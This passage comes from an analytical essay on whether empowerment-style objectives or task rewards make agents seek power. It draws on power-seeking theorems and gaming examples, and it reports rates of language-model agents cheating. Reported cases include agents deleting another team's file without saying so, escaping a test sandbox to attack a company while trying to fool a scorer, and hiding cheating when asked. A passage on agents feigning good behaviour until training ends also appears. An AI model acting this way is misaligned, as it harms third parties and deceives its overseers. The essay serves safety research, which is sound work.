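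A bonus measured in bits also stays the same when one option is exchanged for another, as Krakovna and colleagues note of empowerment. If the shortcut destroyed seven options and created seven different ones, both routes would leave 3 bits, and no value of *b* would stop the agent from taking the shortcut.

### Choosing the weight

With one-off bonuses, any weight *b* between about 0.015 and 0.5 gives good results in both worlds. At *b* = 0.1, for example, the agent preserves the equipment and delivers the parcel. With a weight below this range the agent wrecks the equipment, and with a weight above it the agent abandons the parcel for the workshop.

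The range of workable weights narrows as the world offers more to control. If the workshop held *E* bits instead of 3, the task would be displaced at a weight of 1/(*E* − 1). A workshop with a million end states has about 20 bits, which lowers the threshold to about 0.05. With 68 switches that the agent could set independently, which is not many for an office building or a computer network, the threshold would fall just below 0.015, and no weight would work in both worlds.

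The range of suitable weights also depends on when the agent receives the bonus. Giving it at each of 100 steps in both worlds would move the range to between about 0.00015 and 0.005. A weight of 0.02, which is sensible for a one-off bonus, would then be four times the upper limit. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the bonus by 1 − γ at every step before the last, so an agent that holds 3 bits forever receives 3*b* in total, the same as from a one-off bonus.

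They then choose the highest weight at which the agent still completes its current task. In the first world this would be just under 0.5. This weight protects options strongly, but it also puts the agent as close as possible to abandoning the task, so a longer wait or a better-equipped workshop could make it do so. Garg and colleagues also tried several weights, and the best one differed between tasks. They chose it by how often the agent succeeded, which would not show how much else the agent was acquiring.

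Even a very small weight leaves room for overreach. If the agent could deliver the parcel equally well through the workshop or the corridor, any *b* above zero would send it to the workshop. When gaining an extra bit reduces the task reward, the agent will give up as much as *b* to get it, which at *b* = 0.015 is 1.5% of the parcel's value per bit. Such an agent would complete its task every time while picking up every key and password it could get on the way within that limit, and a test of task success would not detect this.

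A designer could try to remove the displacement. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of adding a bonus that provably leave the task's best policies unchanged. One family of methods subtracts the accumulated bonus at the end of the episode. Another fades the bonus to zero before training finishes, which also addresses the concern in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a lasting bonus may pull an agent away from the best way of doing its task. Either approach would get the parcel delivered. But in the second world the task's best policy is the shortcut, and because neither approach changes that, neither would protect the equipment.

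Garg and colleagues' method for helping agents explore has the same drawback here. It credits every action with the highest empowerment reached anywhere along the agent's path, so the agent loses no credit by moving on. In the second world, the agent starts with all eight options, so both routes get credit for 3 bits and the agent still takes the shortcut.

Rewarding the agent only for changes in the number of bits works better. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) shows that when a reward is the change in a bounded quantity, its total over an episode is also bounded, however long the episode lasts. The agent would get no reward for waiting in the workshop, and it would lose 3*b* by taking the shortcut, unless the designer cancelled that loss at the end. The bonus would still change which plan is best, so the designer would still have to choose a weight.

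## Asking whether a task reward would lead to the same pursuit of power

A bonus for breadth makes an agent gather options that its task doesn't need. This counts against repertoire objectives only if an agent rewarded for its task alone would not gather those options too. The theorems of Turner and colleagues are the main reason to think it often would, but they are easy to overinterpret.

### Power as average attainable reward

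Turner and colleagues' measure of power, which the table for the three exits approximated, has an exact definition. A reward function R gives every state a number, and V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the highest discounted total that any policy could collect from state s. Simply averaging this total over many reward functions has two drawbacks. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't affect, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The definition corrects both:

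POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E<sub>R</sub>[V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E<sub>R</sub> is the average over the reward functions under consideration.

With the same random rewards as in that table, an agent that has been switched off collects one reward R at every later step, for a total of γR/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R. As before, then, being switched off scores 1/2 on average, and having a choice of two states to settle in scores 2/3. If the agent can settle in only one of the two, because the other always sends it back, its POWER falls to about 0.59 at γ = 0.95.

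### What "most reward functions" means

In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent stands at a junction. It can go right to a pair of states where it can settle in either, or left to a pair where it can settle in only one. The left states can be matched with the right ones so that everything the agent can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, where it also has one more option. Turner and colleagues describe this as the right containing a copy of the left.

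If a reward function makes going left the best choice, exchanging the rewards of the matched states makes going right the best choice. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so at least as many favour the right as the left. "Most reward functions" refers to a count of how many functions favour each side among all those we can make by reassigning one function's rewards among the states. The 8/11 in the three-exits world comes from the same kind of counting.

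Few environments have such exact symmetry. A second theorem needs less of it, but covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Only where such an agent ends up affects that average. An agent cannot leave a shutdown state, so if it could settle in at least two other states, most reward functions favour settling elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

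### What the theorems leave open

The count gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers don't choose among them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. A particular reward can easily favour the smaller set of options, as it did with the parcel in the corridor.

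A task reward can also favour destroying options. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer possibilities. Yet a robot rewarded for crossing the room quickly does break it. This is consistent with their claim, because a reward for speed is among the minority of rewards that don't follow the tendency.

Even on average, the move that gives more power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a position with access to three resting states, for a POWER of 3/4. Another move leads more directly to two of the same three states, for a POWER of 2/3. The second move is still optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because going through the more powerful position is usually a detour.

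The theorems also do not show that the agent will harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition. A decision procedure has settings, such as the values it gives to different outcomes. It is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some swap turns every setting that selects A into one that selects B. If *n* different swaps do this without producing the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings select B as select A.

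In the simplest case, a Pac-Man player can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The ghost has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so survival is the best outcome twice as often. A decision procedure can be retargetable without maximising anything. For example, one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only on a 1 is retargetable, but one that always walks into the ghost is not.

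Retargetability connects power-seeking with general ability. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about collecting items from dangerous rooms, an early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for the key or leave for the sword, depending on which is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because much of their usefulness comes from being able to learn whatever task people set.

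The settings have to concern outcomes, though. If only one of a player's five moves avoids death, a procedure that assigns values to the moves themselves will choose a fatal move under most settings.

Changing the values of outcomes can't retarget an agent scored in bits, because its score ignores those values. In the three-exits world, it goes to the workshop whatever the end states are worth. A task reward produces a tendency to pursue power, but with exceptions, and a designer can look for a reward that is one of them. With a repertoire objective, the designer can change the agent's preference only by changing which differences count.

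### How closely empowerment tracks this kind of power

Empowerment and POWER both increase with an agent's options, and two results from 2026 link empowerment to the ability to reach goals. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has already learned a set of skills. It then receives a randomly drawn reward function and uses whichever skill earns the most. If J is the average reward of that best skill, they prove that

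J ≥ I(Z; S₊) / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

so J is at least about half of the skills' effective empowerment, measured in nats. The world must have a finite number of states, and the rewards must be independent, centred on zero and normally distributed. In the simplest version they also have the same spread, with a variance equal to the number of states.

The theorem's guarantee can be weak. Suppose a world has four states, and an agent can go straight to either of two of them and stay there. The agent has one bit (0.69 nats) of effective empowerment, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of about 0.34, but the better of its two options is worth about 1.13 on average.

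The theorem also doesn't establish which of two positions is better. Ji and colleagues compare a position from which an agent can reliably reach two states with one from which it can aim at three but sometimes misses. Suppose the agent in the three-state position hits its target 80% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two states at random. That position has about 0.66 bits of empowerment, while the two-state position has 1 bit. But if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the best skill gets an average reward of about 0.59 from the three-state position and 0.56 from the two-state one. An agent maximising empowerment would therefore choose the two-state position, although it is slightly worse for an unknown task. Even the lower bound can fail in worlds with continuous states.

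*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proves a related inequality. When a fully rational agent makes a single choice, its empowerment cannot exceed a measure of how well it can reach whichever outcome it might want. This measure is the logarithm of the sum, over all outcomes, of the highest probability with which any action produces that outcome. For the panel whose two buttons each produce their own colour nine times out of ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits and this measure is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits.

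In both results, high empowerment guarantees some ability to reach goals, but low empowerment doesn't rule that ability out. So a safety team can't use an agent's empowerment to work out an upper limit on what the agent could achieve.

Turner and colleagues also point out that empowerment over a fixed horizon compares only final states, while POWER counts the whole path. Two positions can therefore have the same empowerment even if only one lets the agent choose what happens on the way. This difference matters when the damage happens before the end.

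### Whether reward maximisers acquire a drive for control

Hayashi and Takahashi make a stronger claim, that an ideal reward-maximising agent also seeks control for its own sake. Their starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans optimally across them. Self-AIXI approximates it by learning to predict its own actions. They add a term to Self-AIXI's objective that measures the gap between its current policy ζ and the reward-optimal policy π*, and show that a version of empowerment can be written as

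variational empowerment = −(gap between π* and ζ) + I(actions; future)

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent has then maximised its empowerment, and that its power-seeking follows directly from this.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The gap closes because the agent learns to act like the reward-optimal policy, and this learning doesn't increase the other term. In the derivation, the actions in that term come from the reward-optimal policy, so the term measures how much influence that policy actually has, which is closer to effective empowerment than to the most influence the agent could have. If both the policy and the world are deterministic, the term is zero bits, because the agent's actions are never in doubt.

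Hayashi and Takahashi's appendix also supports this conclusion, because the added term leaves the optimal policy unchanged and vanishes once the agent has learned that policy. An agent might seek more control while it is still exploring, but in the limit it seeks only as much as its reward makes worthwhile. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect a lasting drive for control in an agent trained only on a task. Designers do create a lasting incentive to seek control when they permanently score an agent on empowerment.

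### When a task stops rewarding power

Under a task reward, an agent benefits from acquiring power only as much as that power helps with the task. Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel 20 steps away, with a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of permanently losing electricity. It could remove that risk by taking over someone else's power supply as a backup. Without the backup it succeeds 98% of the time, so the takeover can gain it at most 2% of the parcel's value. At γ = 0.99, even a two-step detour would reduce the discounted reward by more than that. After the delivery, the backup has no value to the robot.

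Now suppose the robot earns 1 at every step for as long as it keeps a warehouse running. The same risk reduces its expected total reward much more if it looks far ahead.

| Discount factor γ | Total reward with the risk | Total reward without it | Gain from the second supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

An endless task with a long horizon can therefore give an agent reason to overreach a great deal. But if the second supply removed the risk completely, the robot would have no use for a third. A repertoire objective could still reward control of the third as much as control of the second.

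In an open world, however, an agent can rarely be certain that a risk is gone or that a task is complete. Raising its chance of success from 99% to 99.9% gains it 0.9% of the reward, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% gains it another 0.09%. These gains shrink quickly, but the agent stops only when they no longer justify the effort of obtaining them. If copying another password takes almost no effort, the agent may not stop until it has copied every password that could conceivably help.

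The two objectives are most alike when the agent is uncertain about its task. An assistant waiting for its next instruction does best in a position that would let it carry out many possible instructions, which is roughly what POWER measures. But POWER is limited, because no position can be worth more than the best available reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, increasing the number of places to settle from ten to a million raises POWER from 0.91 to almost exactly 1, while the score in bits rises from 3.3 to about 20. The assistant would therefore have much less reason than an agent scored in bits to seek the extra options, unless a few rare instructions were worth far more than the rest.

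### Objections to the power-seeking argument

Thorstad, who gave the earlier bank example, argues that Turner and colleagues' results don't show that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to reach its goals, which might be to save whales. This is a good objection to treating the theorems as proof of catastrophe, but it is less reassuring to a designer worried about overreach. An agent that takes an administrator's password to finish a report has overreached even if it has no other goal.

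Thorstad's second objection is to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Adding Dreamland would then be an easy technical remedy for the danger. But if we expect a sophisticated agent to treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can predict little about its behaviour from the number of states, and that applies to ordinary shutdown too.

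I find this a convincing objection to reading the counts as probabilities. But an agent whose score is the number of distinguishable states it can reach would go to Dreamland, as long as its designers counted the states there as distinct.

Third, an agent acts on the one set of values it has. Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every alternative at 2 or less, and so chooses to be shut down. Many rearrangements of its values would make it resist, but that doesn't mean it could easily have had those values. Similarly, we can list many crimes that someone could commit instead of helping an old woman across the street, but that doesn't mean the person who helps her was close to being someone who would rob her.

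Thorstad also reports a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that, if we assume very little about an agent's designers, only a few aims are widely useful: keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. That is possible, but people are also a large source of chance, so an agent trying to leave less to chance could have a reason to limit what people can do.

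Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. His model is of an agent that chooses among branching plans and ranks the final outcomes at random. Power is useful to such an agent in a precise sense, but we often can't say which of its options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The usefulness of power is a better guide to the agent's choices when it has a good chance of near-absolute power, presumably because an agent that could bring about any outcome would do well whatever it wanted. The argument may therefore be of little use for predicting what a delivery robot will do today, and considerably more use for a system that could control most of an organisation.

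These objections support task rewards much more than repertoire objectives. They are reasons to doubt that agents with other aims will find power worth pursuing, but a repertoire objective rewards power itself. Thorstad also relies on agents having scruples to weigh against power, as people do. A language model may have learned some from human text, but an agent trained from scratch and rewarded only for its own influence has had no obvious opportunity to acquire any.

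### What agents may learn instead of the score

The argument so far depends on the assumption that agents pursue whatever their designers reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, drop this assumption. They consider every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent could have learned to pursue either the coin or the end of the level.

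Training leaves the value of unvisited states open, so Krakovna and Kramar can rearrange those values and still have goals compatible with what the agent did in training. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can either shut down or reach *n* states that it can keep returning to. They prove that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or at least 90% if there are nine such states. This partly answers Thorstad's third objection, because the same training could have produced the rearranged goals.

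Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions the proof needs. The agent must learn a goal drawn at random from the compatible ones. Rewards can't be negative, the discount factor must be high, and the agent must be unable to return to any state it saw in training. This last condition would rarely hold for an office robot, which can usually return to a familiar corridor. The random draw is also doubtful, since training may favour some compatible goals over others. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that results which assume little about designers show at most that designers need to use some judgement.

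An agent trained on a repertoire objective could also learn a goal other than maximising its score. But training rewarded it for having many options in every state it visited, so any goal consistent with that training must favour keeping many options open in those states. A task reward reinforces gaining power only where power helped with the task. A general preference for power therefore seems more likely under a repertoire objective.

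A task reward can also reinforce a desire for power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent with an unintended goal that behaves well because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. This behaviour earns high rewards, so training strengthens the unintended goal that motivates it. The agent may seek power more openly once it recognises that training has ended.

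Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motives that could all score well in training. An agent might want a high reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward, or only for the action it is taking now. If the only reward comes at the end, these two motives produce the same behaviour in training. But a single action is almost never enough to take control of anything important, so an agent that cares only about its current action may be safer.

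If an agent wants reward on the episode, its incentive to seek power depends largely on how long it thinks the episode lasts. An agent rewarded after one short job has little time to gain control and use it, but if it regards its whole deployment as one episode, gaining control could become the best way to secure its reward. Designers can therefore reduce the incentive by keeping episodes short, provided that the agent agrees with them about when an episode ends.

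A third possible motive is to influence how the AI behaves after training, even if that means less reward now. Redwood Research expects developers to notice reward-seeking agents fairly early, for instance when one seizes control of its own scoring. But training that behaviour away could favour agents that want influence and are patient enough to behave well until they have it. A task reward would then have produced an agent that seeks power for its own sake, even though nobody scored it on power.

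## Looking for ways each objective can be satisfied without doing what was meant

A designer who scores an agent on the breadth of what it can do hopes it will gain useful abilities, and one who rewards deliveries hopes parcels will reach the right doors. Either agent may find a way to score highly without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers call this gaming the objective, or reward hacking when the objective is a task reward. Agents game the two kinds of objective in different ways, so part of the comparison is which kind of gaming does less harm.

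### Many bits in a small space

A robot arm could have a million skills, each of which moves its fingertip to a different point on a line one millimetre long and holds it there. Anyone who measured the fingertip's position exactly could tell which skill the arm had used, so the choice of skill would carry log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9, bits of information. An arm that could put a cup down at any of 16 places on a table would score only 4 bits, though nearly everyone would rather have the second arm.

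In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that there is no limit to this. They imagine an agent with K skills, each leading in one step to a separate point inside a ball of radius ε, where the agent then stays. The score uses the agent's state at a random later moment, when it has left the starting point with probability γ, so the information is

I(Z; S₊) = γ log K

The ball can be as small as we like and K as large as we like. If there is a skill for every point on a continuous line, the information is infinite.

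Ji and colleagues show that these skills are nearly useless by considering rewards that change smoothly with position. If moving a distance *d* changes the reward by at most *d*, the average rewards of any two skills in the ball differ by at most 2γε. For the fingertip, ε is half a millimetre, so with distances in metres, the average rewards of the million skills differ by less than 0.001. An agent that learned what people wanted would gain almost nothing from having all of these skills instead of one.

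A real sensor's limited precision lowers the score but may not correct the ranking. With a resolution of a hundredth of a millimetre, the sensor could still distinguish about 100 positions on the line, worth 6.6 bits, and the fingertip would still score higher than the cup. The proof also requires the reward to be smooth. On a touchscreen, a few millimetres can separate cancelling a payment from confirming it, so a designer can't assume that small movements never matter.

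Finite worlds have the same problem if the agent controls the wrong things. Ji and colleagues describe K skills that each reach a different state, with rewards that vary from task to task but are always equal across those K states. The skills still carry γ log K, even though choosing among them never affects the reward.

### Seven switches connected to nothing

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a numerical example. A person stands in a hub with four rooms around it and wants to enter one of them. There is also a board of seven switches that control nothing. A robot decides whether the person can use the doors or the switches, but not both, and the person then has three steps.

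If the robot enables the switches, the person can flip any one of the seven or wait at each step, which makes eight choices. If it enables the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps and then stays there, or can wait in the hub throughout. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count every distinguishable history:

switches: 8³ = 512 histories, so log₂ 512 = 9 bits

doors: 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, so log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits

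A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore enables the switches, and the person can't enter any room. If it enabled the doors instead, the person would always reach the room they wanted.

This version of empowerment counts whole histories, but the original definition, which counts only final states, gives the same ranking. Three steps of flipping switches can leave the board in 64 arrangements, or 6 bits, while three steps through the doors can end in five positions, or 2.32 bits. The gap widens with more time, and over ten steps, counting histories gives 30 bits for the switches and about 5.4 for the doors.

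The example concerns a person's influence, but the calculation is the same whoever is acting. An agent placed in the hub and maximising its own empowerment would choose the switches too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also point out that skill learning maximises a closely related quantity, with the agent's own skill label in place of the person's goal.

They describe a second failure that doesn't carry over in the same way to an agent learning its own skills. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails. If someone rewires it to deliver the other goal instead, the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits about what the person wanted, but the person never gets what they wanted. For the agent, such a swap is harmless because its skill labels meant nothing to begin with, and swapping two of them loses no ability.

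The switches are an extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. Every outcome in these worlds was a possible goal, so there was nothing useless to control. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a measure based on how reliably a person could reach each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Empowerment is therefore a moderately good guide to ability in these worlds. But an open world has many useless things to control, such as the arrangement of pebbles on a beach or the number of blank lines in a file.

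In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues warn that an agent may score highly by disturbing "controllable but meaningless variables". Partly for this reason, they restrict what counts toward the score in their experiments.

### Televisions and falsified inputs

Curiosity has a well-known version of this problem, the noisy television. Suppose an agent earns reward for prediction error, and a screen in its world shows 1,000 dots that each turn black or white at random at every step. If black is 0 and white is 1, the agent's best guess for each dot is 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25 per dot, or 250 in total. Its error from walking down a familiar corridor eventually falls close to zero, so it has good reason to stay in front of the screen.

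*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda et al., 2018) tested agents in a three-dimensional maze containing a television whose picture they could change. The television noticeably slowed the agents in learning to reach the maze's goal, though some reached it with longer training.

TV static alone would not attract an agent that maximises empowerment, but a remote control might. A button that switches to a random channel gives the agent at most one bit of empowerment, since the agent can only press it or not. A remote with a separate key for each of 32 channels gives it 5 bits, more than the doors in the previous example.

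An agent can also game a score by interfering with its own senses. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box", a device that an agent can program to replace its inputs from the world, and considered what several ideal agents would do with it. A reward-seeking agent has the box show the maximum reward at every step. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by guessing its next input correctly, has the box show something easy to predict, such as the same picture forever. A knowledge-seeking agent, which scores by ruling out theories about how the world works, has no use for the box because it learns nothing new from inputs it wrote itself.

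Ring and Orseau did not include an empowerment-seeking agent. Its behavior would depend on whether the designer measures empowerment by the agent's sensor readings or by the true state of the world. The original definition uses sensor readings, and gave 5.93 bits on the open grid described earlier. If the agent could program a box to show a different reading after each of its 3,125 five-step sequences, it would score log₂ 3,125, or about 11.6 bits, without being able to reach any new cells. If the designer measures the true state, the false readings add nothing to the score, though the agent still gets credit for controlling the box's settings. The false readings may even lower the score, because an agent that can't see its surroundings has less control over them.

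An agent that has deceived itself can still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can change the agent's own program. They found that under reasonable conditions the reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The box already supplies its reward, so it only needs to keep existing.

### How often agents cheat on tasks

The classic case of a gamed task reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Clark and Amodei (2016) trained an agent on the game and wanted it to finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

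Language-model agents now do something similar in ordinary software work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports results from it in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

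| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences at the top of the table are less certain than they look. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, so training on tasks doesn't inevitably lead to a high rate of cheating.

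Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than fooling a scorer. According to Faisal, it includes crossing boundaries the agent should respect and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. This is a side effect as well as gaming, because the agent freed the space in a way that harmed another team.

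Low rates of cheating may not last when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

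Asking the agents afterwards doesn't reliably reveal cheating. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating on its cybersecurity tests, and described it as wrong less than half the time. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least occasionally, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

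There are no comparable figures for repertoire objectives because hardly anyone deploys agents trained on them alone, so the comparison has to rest mainly on argument.

### Whether fidgeting is the safer failure

One argument for repertoire objectives is that gaming them is often harmless. An agent that wiggles a fingertip or flips disconnected switches wastes little besides electricity. A task score usually depends on something outside the agent, such as a test file or another company's server, so an agent that games it may have to interfere with things people use. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

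Fidgeting can also leave an agent with little incentive to seek more influence. An agent with a fixed set of actions and a fixed horizon can't score more than the logarithm of the number of action sequences available to it. In the example with the switches, 12 actions over three steps give a maximum of about 10.75 bits. The switches already provide 9, so controlling anything else could add at most about 1.75. That seems an advantage to me, although a longer horizon raises the maximum, and a robot with continuous movements may not have a maximum.

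Task gaming may also teach a model worse habits. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. An agent that wiggles its fingertip breaks no rule and deceives nobody, because it has the influence its designer asked for. It may therefore be less likely to learn a general habit of ignoring what people want, though I know of no experiment testing this.

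On the other hand, much task gaming also does little damage, as with the boat in the lagoon. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, which a language model sorted by type and severity. About 79% involved negligible or minor harm, 17% significant harm and 3% severe harm. These figures are only a rough guide, because the model labelled just 6% of the reports as reward hacking and people probably post more often about dramatic incidents. The accompanying essay of the same title argues that the losses are small because people now give these models small tasks.

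The same reasoning applies to fidgeting. An agent scored in bits has no reason to choose a dead switch over one that controls a hospital's ventilation, unless the dead one is easier to reach. Many of the things an agent can fiddle with in a laboratory simulation are harmless, but in a working building or on a company's network, many are connected to systems that people use.

The more serious objection to repertoire objectives is that an agent may be more dangerous when it pursues them as intended than when it games them. Fidgeting is useless, so designers who see it will change the score until it stops. They might stop counting fingertip positions or remove the dead switches from the list. Each correction removes an easy, mostly harmless way to score and leaves those that require real influence. In Crafter, the agents scored by gathering materials and making tools, which is what the objective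 was supposed to produce. Similar behavior could well be overreach in a setting where the things to gather were passwords instead of saplings.

Correcting a task reward usually has the opposite effect. If designers change the boat race's reward so that only finishing counts, a high score means the boat has finished, which is what they wanted. The agent may still gather more power than it needs along the way, but the correction doesn't reward power itself.

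I think this objection outweighs the argument from harmless failure for any agent that people would deploy. People would rarely deploy an agent that only made pointless movements, so most deployed agents with a repertoire objective would have scores that reflected real influence. The argument from harmless failure is stronger for early experiments, where a badly specified repertoire score will often produce an agent that does nothing interesting.

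## Reading the evidence from trained agents

If repertoire objectives are most dangerous when they work, we should look at agents that pursue them successfully. Researchers have built some, mostly in games and simulations, so we can compare their behavior with what the definitions and theorems predict.

### Lava, bridges and staircases

In an early demonstration, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gave an agent twelve actions in a block world inspired by Minecraft. It could step in four directions, pick up or put down a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing.

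This agent had no training and instead planned with an exact model of its world, including how lava would flow. Before each move, it simulated every action open to it. From each resulting state, it tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different positions where it ended up. It then took the action with the highest count. The logarithm of the count estimates the agent's empowerment, but only over its own position, so blocks and lava mattered only if they helped or hindered its movement.

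In one world, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the ground. Standing next to lava killed the agent. A dead agent could not move, so every sequence of actions ended in the same place, the count was one and the empowerment was zero bits. The agent therefore avoided lava even though dying carried no penalty. In nearly every run, it quickly dug up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It usually did not disturb the blocks that held the lava back.

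In another world, lava spread from one corner across open ground. No agent died in about 50 runs. Some agents dug tunnels and sealed the entrance behind them, and others stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. Most often, agents placed a block at the level of the lava and stood on it while the lava covered the ground around them. They protected their surroundings only when doing so preserved their own freedom of movement. The lava had little effect on their choices until it had already cut off many of the positions they could have reached.

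Some of this caution may come from how the agent estimated its empowerment. By the exact definition, a position counts in full even if only one sequence of actions leads there. With 1,000 random samples, the agent would have only about a 10% chance of finding a position that one sequence in 10,000 reaches. As Salge and colleagues point out, the estimate is therefore biased towards states whose options the agent can reach in several ways. An agent that computed its empowerment exactly might be more willing to stand where one wrong step is fatal.

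Salge and colleagues also tested the agent with different bodies, each for 1,000 turns in a small world made mostly of earth. An agent that could climb one block at a time built staircases. One that could fly dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which only got in its way. An agent that could do neither mostly stayed put, because it could not have climbed out of a hole.

They then estimated how much empowerment each world would give an agent with a different body. The climber and the flyer had each made a world that suited its own body better than the other's. While the climber was building, the empowerment available to a flyer varied widely, because the climber's score did not depend on it. No other agent was present, but this is a reason to expect that an agent scored on its own options will rearrange a shared space to suit itself.

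Salge and colleagues expect that a task reward, such as a large penalty for touching lava, would also have kept the agent alive but would not have led it to dig caves to gain mobility. They present this difference as an advantage of empowerment. If they are right, a designer worried about overreach would prefer the penalty, because the agent would rearrange less of its world.

### Gathering and building in Crafter

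The 2014 agent had a perfect model of a tiny world. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues studied agents that had to learn from experience in Crafter, a much larger world.

Two policies, trained together, controlled the agent in turn. In each episode, the first acted for 100 steps, and the second then took over for up to 900. The second policy was given a randomly drawn label, a list of 16 numbers, that specified which skill to perform. A classifier tried to infer the label by comparing what the agent was carrying at the handover and some time later, and the second policy scored well when the classifier succeeded.

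The first policy's reward was the average expected score of eight random skills from its current state. In one episode, the policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, various skills went on to make a pickaxe, mine stone, build a furnace, plant a sapling, sleep or kill an enemy.

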